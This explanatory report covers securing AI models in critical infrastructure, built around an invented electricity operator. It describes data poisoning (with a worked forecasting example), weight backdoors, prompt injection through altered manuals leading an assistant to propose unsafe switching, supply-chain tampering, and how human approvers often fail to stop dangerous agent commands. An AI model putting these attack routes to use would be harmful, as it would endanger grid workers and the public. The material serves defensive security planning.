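# Security of AI systems in critical infrastructure: protecting models and data from tampering, loss and unauthorised access

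## What AI systems in infrastructure consist of and what protecting them means

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as energy, water, transport, health and communications, whose disruption would seriously harm the public. The engineers who run them have used statistical models for many years. More recently they have added machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data, and large language models, which take in and produce text. An electricity company may now use one model to forecast tomorrow's demand, another to spot transformers close to failing, and a third to find the right page in a manual.

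An attacker can make any of these models go wrong. Protecting them means preventing unauthorised people and programs from changing or destroying the models and data, limiting who and what can access them, and keeping the service running if a model fails despite these measures. Much of this work is ordinary computer security, but the rest is specific to AI or to infrastructure and requires some specialised terms.

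### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Unlike an office network, infrastructure relies on computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, known collectively as operational technology (OT). All 16 sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure use OT, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

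The basic pattern is a loop in which a sensor measures something, such as the oil temperature in a transformer, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker. The actuator changes the state of the equipment, and the sensor measures the result. In the field, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs a control program repeatedly. At remote sites, it may be a remote terminal unit (RTU), which does a similar job and reports back by radio, cable or satellite.

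A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system connects the field sites to a control centre. It collects readings from the sites, shows them to operators and sends the operators' commands back. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls the field devices every 5 or 60 seconds, while the control loops run in cycles of milliseconds to minutes. A database called a historian stores the readings, so it is an obvious source of training data.

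OT used to be fairly isolated, running on specialised hardware with protocols that few outsiders knew. Operators have since moved to standard computers and operating systems and opened connections for remote access and business use. AI tends to reduce this isolation further, since a model needs data from the plant and often runs on machines outside it.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The AI uses in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies.

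| Purdue level | What is there | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplies the readings from which models learn |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | Small ready-made models that flag anomalies or balance load on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and operations management | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
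| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, analysis of exported plant data, threat detection |

An AI agent, in the last row, is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text or predictions. Predictive models currently work mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, but only by convention. A language model connected to the control network would be an exception.

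### An invented electricity operator

The worked examples all concern one invented electricity operator with a peak demand of 2,000 megawatts (MW). It runs three AI systems.

- A demand forecaster predicts consumption for each hour of the next day, and planners use the forecast to decide which power stations to have ready. It learned from three years of hourly records, which makes 3 × 365 × 24 = 26,280 of them.
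- A fault predictor watches 400 transformers and flags the ones that look likely to fail, so that a crew can inspect them.
- A language-model assistant reads manuals and procedures and drafts switching plans. A switching plan is the ordered list of breakers and switches that staff must open and close, for instance to take a line out of service for repair.

The forecaster and the fault predictor belong at level 3, and the assistant belongs at level 4. None of them operates a breaker by itself, but they can still do harm because people act on their output. A forecast that is too low leaves too few power stations ready for a cold evening, and a bad switching plan could put voltage on a line where a crew is working.

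### The parts an attacker can reach

For security purposes, it helps to break an AI system into the parts that somebody could tamper with separately.

- Training data: here the 26,280 demand records and the service histories of the transformers. Inserting or altering such data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants is data poisoning.
- Model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Someone who can write to the weights file can skip the data altogether. Either route can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present.
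- Model software, meaning the code that prepares the inputs, loads the weights and runs the calculation, along with all the open-source libraries it calls.
- Live inputs, such as this morning's transformer temperatures. Altering live measurements so that software forms a wrong picture of the physical system is false data injection.
- Retrieved documents, which matter most for the assistant. A manual can carry a prompt injection: text placed in a language model's input that it follows as an instruction, against its operator's intent.
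- Credentials: the passwords, keys and tokens with which people and programs prove who they are. They are worth stealing mainly because they open the way to everything else on the list.
- Computing hardware, whether in the operator's own server room or in a cloud provider's.
- Outside suppliers of any of the above.

In *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count data sources, labelling, weights, document collections, software libraries, hardware, cloud services and update channels as parts of the AI supply chain. To keep track of these, an operator needs an AI bill of materials, a list of the data, models, software and suppliers an AI system depends on. Shared suppliers also create a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables several supposedly independent systems at once. For example, two otherwise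 unconnected utilities could fail on the same day because they use the same vendor's model.

An attack can involve several parts of a system. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case much like the invented operator's assistant. An adversary tampers with an upstream source of documents or updates, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an engineer who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. This could be classed as prompt injection, data poisoning, a supply-chain compromise or deception of a person, depending on which step is examined. The case does not show how often such attacks happen, but it suggests that a defender who guards only the weights file, or only the network, leaves several other routes open to attackers.

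### Integrity, availability and access control

Integrity means that nobody has changed data, models or software without authorisation. Availability means that people can use a system and its data when they need them. The US government standard *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (NIST, 2004) classes destroying information, as well as modifying it, as a loss of integrity. It defines a loss of availability as a disruption of access or use.

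The forecaster's training file shows how these differ. If an intruder lowers the recorded demand for 300 winter evenings, that is unauthorised modification. The file still opens, retraining runs without an error, and the planners may notice nothing until the weather turns cold. If the intruder deletes the file, that is destruction. The operator will find out at the next retraining at the latest, and can recover if it kept a copy the intruder could not reach. If the intruder instead floods the network link to the server so that nobody can load the file, the operator loses access to the records, though they are all still correct.

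A deleted file is also unavailable, so its official classification matters less to grid operators than whether staff notice the problem. Staff notice a missing file or a dead link fairly soon and can switch to a fallback, the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when the AI system is unavailable or distrusted. They have no reason to switch if data or a model is modified without their noticing.

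An attacker can also attack a model's availability without breaking into anything. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes "energy-latency" attacks, which interfere with other users' timely access to a model and require only permission to query it.

Access control helps protect these properties through rules and mechanisms that determine which person, program or AI agent may read, change or run something. NIST's *access control* glossary entry collects definitions that cover programs and processes as well as human users, and the doors of buildings as well as files. At the invented operator, sensible rules might let planners read the demand records, let one data-collection program add new ones, and require a colleague's approval before anyone edits old ones. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task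 requires. The assistant, for example, needs permission to read manuals but not to edit them.

Confidentiality is the third classic property, and an attacker breaches it by obtaining information without authorisation. According to NIST, it usually ranks below integrity and availability in OT, with safety as an overriding concern. This ranking makes sense for a power grid, where a leaked temperature reading harms nobody, but confidentiality also helps protect integrity and availability. An attacker who knows a model's structure and weights can mount stronger attacks on it than one who has to guess them. CISA and its partners also warn that a central store of plant data would help an attacker plan a more targeted attack on the equipment. Stealing a copy of the fault predictor changes nothing at the operator on the day of the theft, but it lets the thief test the model in private to find out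 which readings it fails to flag.

Engineers in this field also distinguish security from functional safety. Functional safety means that equipment works correctly, so that the process does not harm people, property or the environment. For example, a relay that disconnects an overheating transformer is a safety device, while preventing someone from changing its settings is security.

Safety and security usually support each other, but they can conflict. Locking a control screen after three wrong passwords is good security but could be dangerous in an emergency. Safety engineers also tend to plan for random faults by building in spare equipment. NIST cautions that this redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack, because an attacker chooses the moment and can hit the spare as well.

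### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short value used to check a file's integrity. It is computed from the file and almost certainly changes if the file changes. One common method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If the operator computes the hash of its 26,280 records today and again next month, and the values match, it can be confident that no digit has changed. If somebody has altered even one reading, the new value will look completely different.

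Anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who alters the file can also replace the hash stored next to it. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make, and it shows that they approved the file in exactly its present form. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make new signatures. An intruder without the secret key can still damage the file but cannot pass the damaged version off as approved.

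The operator cannot use either tool to check whether the contents were correct to begin with. If someone poisons the records before the data manager signs them, the signature will still pass every later check.

Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, but these sometimes turn out to be easier than people thought. In July 2026, researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No production system was at risk. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly stated that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies support the US government's call to move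 to those standards faster. A faster move is especially important for infrastructure, because OT equipment stays in service so long that a controller bought today may still be checking signatures many years from now.

### Rules that come from data

Most of what this section has covered so far would apply to any important software. But an AI model's rules come from training data, not from a programmer. The US National Security Agency and its partners point out in *AI Data Security* (2025) that an attacker who can manipulate the data can therefore manipulate the model's logic too.

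A toy version of the forecaster makes this concrete. Let it predict evening demand as 1,200 MW plus *w* megawatts for every degree below 15 °C, where *w* is the only weight. It has three training records:

- 5 degrees below: 1,400 MW, an excess of 200 over the base
- 10 degrees below: 1,600 MW, an excess of 400
- 20 degrees below: 2,000 MW, an excess of 800

The usual method, least squares, picks the *w* that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For a model of this form, that means multiplying each temperature gap by its excess, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared gaps:

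*w* = (5 × 200 + 10 × 400 + 20 × 800) / (5² + 10² + 20²) = 21,000 / 525 = 40

For an evening 20 degrees below the threshold, the model correctly predicts 1,200 + 20 × 40 = 2,000 MW. If an attacker changes the last record from 2,000 to 1,700 MW without altering the program, the same calculation gives 15,000 / 525, or about 28.6 MW per degree. The forecast for the same evening drops to roughly 1,771 MW, leaving the planners 229 MW short.

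The attack would work the same way with 26,280 records instead of three, but one false entry would barely change the result. A real attacker would have to alter many more entries or choose them cleverly.

An engineer inspecting the toy model might catch the change, if they knew the region well enough to find 28.6 MW per degree suspiciously low. But a neural network may have thousands or billions of weights, and a single weight seldom means anything that a person could compare with experience. In ordinary source code, a reviewer can see that somebody has changed an alarm threshold from 95 degrees to 120. Comparing an old weights file with a new one is less informative, because legitimate retraining changes the numbers too. Tools for explaining a model's decisions exist, but CISA and its partners regard it as an open question whether they are good enough for OT.

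Models can also go wrong without an attacker. Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was trained on, as when thousands of households buy heat pumps and electricity demand changes. Control room operators may find it hard to tell drift from slow poisoning.

Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but NIST observes that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. It adds that researchers have a history of publishing defences that stronger attacks then break. Operators can still protect a weights file with access control, encryption and audit logs, as they would any other file. They do better to rely on these measures and on checks around the model than on the model's own resistance to manipulation.

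### Who attacks

Criminals mostly want money, and an operator that cannot use its systems is under pressure to pay. Their numbers or capabilities may also be growing. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported a wave of attacks on utilities in August 2026 and linked it to attackers' use of AI.

States can be patient attackers. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a campaign that ran for years through compromised internet-connected devices. Court records list US power companies and the Department of Energy among its targets. An attacker with this much time could plausibly alter training data gradually.

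Insiders, such as disgruntled employees, already have valid credentials and know which records matter, so defences against outsiders don't stop them. Honest staff can cause the same damage by mistake.

A supplier may not know it has been compromised. The attacker alters a model or software update at the supplier, the supplier ships it as usual, and the operator's authorised engineers install it.

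## How much damage a breach could do

Operators cannot guard every file, account and supplier equally well, so before choosing protections they need to know which breaches would do the most damage. The simplest way to find out is to assume that an attacker has succeeded and work out what would happen next. The likelihood of an attack also matters, but it is much harder to estimate, especially for attacks with few or no precedents.

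### The cost of one bad forecast

Suppose an intruder tampers with the invented operator's demand forecaster so that its forecast is 200 MW too low for three hours one winter evening. The planners then schedule 200 × 3 = 600 megawatt-hours (MWh) less electricity than customers will want.

On most evenings the operator can cover such a gap from reserves, which are power stations and imports kept ready for surprises. If that costs an extra $200 per MWh, the total is 600 MWh × $200 = $120,000, and customers notice nothing. If the reserves are already in use, the operator has to cut off some customers to keep demand in line with supply. Assuming this costs those customers $10,000 per MWh, the same error does $6 million of damage, 50 times as much.

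Economists call the $10,000 figure the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour they wanted and did not get. MISO, which runs the power market in much of the central United States, uses the same figure, after federal regulators let it raise the value from $3,500 (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). But $10,000 is probably too low for a damage estimate. Hansen (2024), in *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts*, a presentation on MISO's proposal, described it as a low-end estimate. It is low partly because utilities often cut off homes first, and homes lose much less per megawatt-hour than businesses do.

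Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) drew on a survey of Texas customers about hypothetical power cuts, using what households would pay to avoid them and what businesses estimated they would cost. The Texas regulator adopted the analysis, according to Utility Dive. Both Brattle and MISO found that the cost per megawatt-hour falls over the first few hours of a cut. Neither gives a figure for three hours, so the last column of the table uses the two-hour and four-hour values as bounds.

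| Who loses power | Two-hour cut, per MWh | Four-hour cut, per MWh | Cost of losing 600 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers, Texas | $21,326 | $13,340 | $8.0–12.8 million |
| All customers, MISO | $23,545 | $18,342 | $11.0–14.1 million |
| Homes only, Texas | $3,303 | $2,039 | $1.2–2.0 million |
| Homes only, MISO | $2,420 | $1,477 | $0.9–1.5 million |

If the cut affected all kinds of customers, $8 million to $14 million would be a better estimate of the damage than $6 million. If the operator could limit the cut to homes, the damage might be under $2 million.

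The $200 for reserves is an assumed price for an evening when they are plentiful. Prices jump once reserves run short. Under MISO's rules at the time of Hansen's presentation, even a small shortage added $1,100 per MWh to the price of energy, and MISO was proposing to lower that first step to $600. At those prices, covering the gap would cost between $360,000 and $660,000 even if nobody lost power.

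Some harm doesn't show up in these sums. A bad switching plan, for example, could kill a crew member without cutting power to any customer. It seems better to list deaths, injuries and wrecked equipment alongside the financial losses than to put a price on them.

### What makes the damage larger or smaller

The damage a breach could do depends mainly on how much authority the AI has, how quickly its outputs take effect, how many sites share the same model or supplier, how long the tampering goes unnoticed, and whether there is a fallback.

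An AI system's authority limits what an attacker can do directly by compromising it. The forecaster only advises, so a planner who knows that cold evenings need about 2,000 MW can question a forecast of 1,800. If the forecast started and stopped power stations automatically, nobody would have the chance to question it. Attacks on controllers at US water utilities in July 2026 did not involve AI systems, but their impact also depended partly on whether the controller monitored equipment or ran it, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

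An AI system can have more influence than its formal authority suggests, though, because people often rely too heavily on automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias. If engineers sign every switching plan the assistant drafts, the assistant's output in practice determines what gets switched, even if the procedure leaves that decision to the engineers. An operator can get some idea of how heavily staff rely on the assistant by counting how often they reject or correct a draft.

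The damage a breach can do depends partly on how fast the AI system acts compared with how long people take to step in. Thapa and colleagues suggest measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment, since a quick alarm is little use if nobody can act on it. If it takes 1 minute for an alarm to sound, 5 to check that it is genuine, 10 to reach someone with the authority to decide, and 4 to disconnect the model, containment takes 20 minutes. A day-ahead forecast leaves plenty of time for this, but a model that adjusts voltages every few seconds could have acted hundreds of times before anyone stopped it.

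When operators share a vendor, the damage from a breach can grow faster than the number of sites affected. Suppose five operators, each the size of the invented one, buy their forecaster from the same vendor and can draw on 500 MW of common reserves. If each forecast is 200 MW too low on a different evening, the reserves cover every gap, and the total cost is 5 × $120,000 = $600,000. If one tampered update makes all five forecasts too low on the same evening, the region is short by 1,000 MW. The reserves cover half of the shortfall for $300,000. The other 500 MW goes unserved for three hours, which is 1,500 MWh and costs $15 million at $10,000 per MWh. The total is $15.3 million, about 25 times the cost of the same errors on separate evenings.

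A shared supplier can cause widespread disruption even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

The damage also grows with every day that tampering goes unnoticed. If reserves cover the gap each time, a forecast that is 200 MW too low on 30 evenings costs $3.6 million. A more patient attacker could lower the forecast by only 20 MW, which costs $12,000 an evening and looks like ordinary forecasting error. The same damage would then take 300 evenings, but the tampering might well go unnoticed for that long. Delay also makes recovery harder, because every backup made after the tampering contains the tampered version.

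A fallback limits the damage once staff switch to it. The FBI and EPA found that the damage from an attack on the water utilities also depended on whether they could switch to manual operation. But a fallback helps less if it relies on the same data as the system it replaces. Planners who stop using the forecasting model and estimate demand from last year's records gain little if the intruder altered those records too.

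The operator can go through its three systems in this way before it has settled on any protection.

| | Demand forecaster | Fault predictor | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible result | Power cuts on a cold evening | A transformer fails, perhaps with a fire | A live line kills a crew member |
| Time before an output takes effect | Up to a day | Weeks or months | Minutes to days |
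| Likely first sign of tampering | Demand runs above the forecast | A transformer fails without a warning | A colleague spots a wrong step |
| Fallback | Estimates from similar past days | Inspections on a fixed schedule | Staff write the plan from the manuals |

These entries are judgements, and a real operator would want its control-room staff and safety engineers to debate them. Based on these entries, the assistant probably deserves attention first, even though its mistakes may cause little loss of electricity. Tampering with the fault predictor could go unnoticed for longest, although the predictor looks harmless from day to day.

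### How a local error spreads

The estimate so far covers only the operator's own customers, but failures in a power grid can spread beyond them. When a line shuts down, the electricity it carried shifts to other lines almost at once. Suppose three identical lines each carry 100 MW and can safely carry 140 MW. If one fails, the other two must carry 150 MW each, so automatic protection disconnects one of them. The last line then has to carry all 300 MW and disconnects too, so one fault shuts down the whole route even though every line had spare capacity.

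Grid operators guard against this by running the system so that it can survive the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1. In the toy example, they would keep the total at or below 280 MW, which two lines could carry. A forecast that is too low can use up this margin unintentionally. Planners who expect 260 MW may see no reason to limit the total, which then reaches 300 MW. Water pumps, hospitals and phone networks also need electricity, so a large enough power cut soon causes problems for them too.

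Digital dependencies are harder to see because they don't follow the power lines. The maintenance team might use the same low forecast to choose an evening to take a line out of service, and the trading desk might use it to sell power that the operator will need. Each decision looks reasonable, and staff may take the agreement between them as confirmation that the forecast is right.

Thapa and colleagues describe a similar chain of events, in which a poisoned forecast leads to a bad decision about which power stations to run, relays then disconnect equipment, and the result is an outage across several systems. They also warn that automated protection systems can make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another.

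In the grid-assistant scenario, the unsafe switching action that the engineer accepts may damage nothing by itself, but it changes protection settings, or assumptions about which power stations to run, in ways that put more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools and automated workflows then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. It may also be unclear whether the vendor or the operator is responsible for fixing the problem.

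This scenario illustrates the framework at the centre of the CSIRO review, published in August 2026, which divides the risk from frontier AI (large, general-purpose systems such as language models and agents) into five dimensions:

- Capability emergence: the new forms of attack and defence that AI makes possible.
- Infiltration pathways: the ways in through data, models and suppliers.
- Cross-system propagation: the spread of a failure from one system to others.
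- Control authority: whether people, the AI or the attacker really determine what happens.
- Response capacity: whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover from a failure.

The framework helps operators look beyond the model itself, since checking whether a forecaster resists poisoning covers only part of one dimension. But the review is a qualitative synthesis. Thapa and colleagues used judgement to sort 226 sources with 50 questions, and they caution that the number of sources on a topic doesn't show how often incidents happen. Only 23 of the sources bear on spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities, and the researchers call the evidence on AI-driven cascades sparse. The review can therefore help an operator find possible routes for a failure, but not estimate the probability of any of them.

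### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The evidence for cascades without AI is much better. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs, almost minute by minute, how a local problem in Ohio became one of the largest power failures in North American history. The blackout involved no AI or attack, but it shows what can happen when operators no longer know the true state of the grid.

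The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio whose customers were using about 12,080 MW that afternoon. MISO was responsible for monitoring the wider region. One of its main tools was a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from many places into one consistent picture. At about 12:15 its results stopped matching the measurements because its data didn't show that a line was out of service. An analyst corrected the problem but went to lunch without remembering to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but missing information about another line then caused the program to fail again. It was not fully working until 16:04.

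At 13:31, a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shut down. FirstEnergy did not check whether its grid could survive another loss. Investigators later found through simulations that losing the unit was a critical step towards the blackout.

At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. The control room received no further alarms, and nothing warned the operators that the alarms had stopped. The rest of the system kept collecting largely correct measurements and passing them to neighbouring organisations. The operators could have checked the screens by hand, but they didn't know they needed to because they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well.

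When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a spare, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a small-scale common-cause failure, and a spare server loaded with the same tampered model weights would offer no more protection. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds.

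FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed it. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. An operator first told them about the alarms at 15:42.

By then, three major transmission lines had shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and the second and third failed at 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings.

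At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned FirstEnergy's control room to say that the last of the three lines had briefly tripped and come back. The operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Other callers described possible line trips and overloads, but the operators trusted their own out-of-date information and did not connect the reports.

Smaller lines in northern Ohio started to fail at 15:39. Just before 16:06 another major line shut down, and the failures became a full cascade. By 16:12 parts of the northeastern United States and Canada had separated into electrical islands. Operators had nearly two hours to notice and respond between the alarm failure and the start of the cascade, but about six minutes once it began.

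The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario. That demand was roughly 31 times the invented operator's peak. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's economic output fell by 0.7% that August, and the country lost a net 18.9 million working hours.

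A breach is not likely to do this much damage. The blackout required overgrown trees, an offline power station, stalled software and several communication failures on the same afternoon, and the Task Force concluded that it was preventable. But an attacker might be able to create some of these conditions deliberately. AI tools that sort alarms or estimate the state of the grid play much the same role as FirstEnergy's alarm software, and an attacker who stopped one from reporting could leave operators just as unaware.

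### Does AI add much to the danger?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that AI is the wrong thing to worry about. Attackers mostly get in through unchanged passwords and devices that should not be on the internet, and they can do serious harm without attacking an AI model.

From 27 July 2026, intruders reached programmable logic controllers at US water systems over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, which stopped utilities from monitoring or controlling the equipment. The FBI and EPA received reports of lost water pressure and flooding, and at least one organisation found altered control programs. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The attackers hit utilities of all sizes. Some controllers were online through cellular modems that a vendor or contractor may have installed without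 documenting them.

By 4 August, sources had told reporters of possible intrusions in at least a dozen states but knew of no widespread disruption to water supplies, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026). *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Minnesota officials counted more than 30 targeted systems in their state alone. CISA said more than 100 internet-exposed systems were attacked nationwide in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. By October, Greig (2026) was writing of hundreds in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*.

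Greig also wrote that much of the affected equipment should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and was not separated from the rest of the network. ABC's sources named Iran as the prime suspect, though officials had not confirmed this at the time. The security company Unit 42 later found that an Iran-linked group had spent 18 months building tools to tamper with industrial controllers, and that its targets included US water utilities. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group needed no secret software flaw to get in, because the controllers were reachable from the internet.

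None of these accounts describes tampering with an AI model, and Thapa and colleagues report no case in which such tampering disrupted infrastructure. The sceptic is therefore right about priorities. A utility with an unprotected controller on the open internet should secure it before spending anything on looking for backdoors in model weights.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that AI adds no danger. Many operators are still new to using AI, and if a poisoned forecasting model merely looked inaccurate, its owner might blame drift and retrain it without recording an attack. This doesn't show that undetected attacks have happened.

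AI gives attackers new routes in and makes old ones more useful to them. A utility could disconnect every controller from the internet and still install a tampered model update from a trusted vendor, or let its AI assistant read a manual that somebody has altered. An intruder who uses a stolen password to falsify old demand records can now also influence tomorrow's forecast, if the model learns from those records.

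The FBI and EPA noted that third parties had set up similar networks for several of the water utilities that were attacked, which could let attackers repeat a successful attack on other customers. A model that many utilities get from one vendor creates the same risk, and the attacker might not have to break into each utility separately.

Greig reported that attackers' use of AI has rapidly lowered the barrier to sophisticated attacks on OT, which is a reason to fix exposed devices and weak passwords sooner, even at a utility that uses no AI itself. Thapa and colleagues add that these attackers still need access to the target and knowledge of the particular plant.

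The danger AI adds therefore varies greatly between operators. At the invented operator, where people review every output and can work without the models, it is probably modest today. That would change if the operator let the forecaster start power stations automatically or connected the assistant to the breakers.

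## Deciding what the AI may control and where it connects

The invented operator's forecaster only advises planners. An operator can make design decisions like this before buying or building anything. The sensible order is to decide first whether it needs AI at all, then whether the AI only advises or also acts, then where the model runs, and then which connections it gets. Each decision limits the options for the next, since a model that only advises never needs a connection to a breaker.

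The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published on 3 December 2025 covers all four decisions. It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn about it.
- Consider how the AI would be used in OT: the business case, the security of plant data, the role of vendors and the difficulties of integration.
- Establish governance and assurance, so that everyone knows who is responsible and nobody puts a model into production before testing it elsewhere.
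- Embed oversight and failsafes, so that people can monitor the AI and bypass it when it fails.

The guidance is voluntary. Its publishers note that current international AI standards are mostly written for office IT, a gap that NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure may narrow.

### Whether to use AI at all

CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before adopting AI. Every AI system adds hardware, software and data flows to maintain and defend.

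Their worked example is a fictional company with an industrial generator that breaks down too often and costs too much to maintain. The company wants a model that detects likely failures 30 days ahead, and it sets conditions before choosing one. The system must protect the collected data in transit and in storage, and log any access or change. Data collection must not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and alarms must include enough context for staff to act on them. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%.

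Setting a numerical target in advance lets operators compare AI with cheaper options. For example, a generator might be out of action for 200 hours a year, with a target of 150. If an ordinary temperature alarm would reduce the downtime to 160 hours, operators would have to justify the AI's cost and risk by the remaining 10 hours alone.

The condition on false alarms is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose 4 of the invented operator's 400 transformers fail in a typical year, and the fault predictor checks each transformer once a month, or 4,800 checks a year in total. If 1% of the checks on healthy transformers raise a false alarm, crews get about 48 false alarms a year. Even if the predictor also catches all four failures, only one alarm in 13 is real, and crews may start to respond less urgently.

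The generator example lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early. For a transformer that could catch fire, missing a failure would be worse, so the operator's own version should also set a limit on missed failures.

### Whether the AI advises or acts

The forecaster could show planners a forecast, propose a schedule, start power stations once a planner approves, or start them by itself. Each step lets a compromised model do more before anyone notices.

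For AI systems that only advise, CISA and its partners suggest running the recommendations through the operator's existing process for approving changes. They are more cautious about systems that control equipment, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, but do not call for a ban. Where a model does update control logic, the system could pass the decision to a person if a value is unsafe or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

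They are stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. These models can produce false statements that sound plausible, and developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question may get different answers.

AI agents carry more risk because they act through other software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Operators should increase an agent's autonomy in phases, and the agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. The designer or operator, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

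A human approver may be a weak safeguard, though. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it sells. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so control-room staff might do better.

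Time pressure may make people's errors worse when they use AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, people under time pressure relied more heavily on the AI and their errors became more severe, although they did not follow wrong advice more often.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, all of which an operator can influence.

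One remedy is to ask for fewer and larger approvals. An engineer who receives 96 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most five minutes for each, but could spend up to two hours on each of four complete plans. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 39% of whole plans but only 3% of individual requests. This may be partly because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but it suggests that they read plans.

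Another remedy is a limit that works even when nobody is paying attention. If the operator let the forecaster adjust the schedule by itself, separate software could cap each adjustment at 50 MW. A three-hour error would come to at most 150 MWh and cost up to $30,000 to cover from reserves, compared with $120,000 for the 200 MW error. The cap is useful only if an attacker who controls the model can't change the cap too.

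### Where the model runs

A model can run on the operator's own machines or on a cloud provider's.

| | On site | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The operator decides who can change the model, but has to do the checking itself | The provider may have better security staff, but can change the model, and a breach there may affect many customers |
| Availability | Keeps working when outside links fail, but may depend on one or two servers | Has plenty of spare machines, but depends on the link and the provider |
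| Cost | Mostly fixed | Mostly depends on use |
| Maintenance | The operator installs updates and replaces hardware | The provider does most of this, on its own timetable |

A cloud-hosted model can be available more of the time, on average, than one hosted on site. Suppose the cloud service works 99.9% of the time and the link to it 99.5%. If they fail independently, both work about 99.4% of the time, leaving the operator without the model for about 53 hours a year. A single on-site server that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. But a winter storm that cuts the link may also bring the high demand that planners most need to forecast, whereas a server fault is no more likely during the storm than at any other time.

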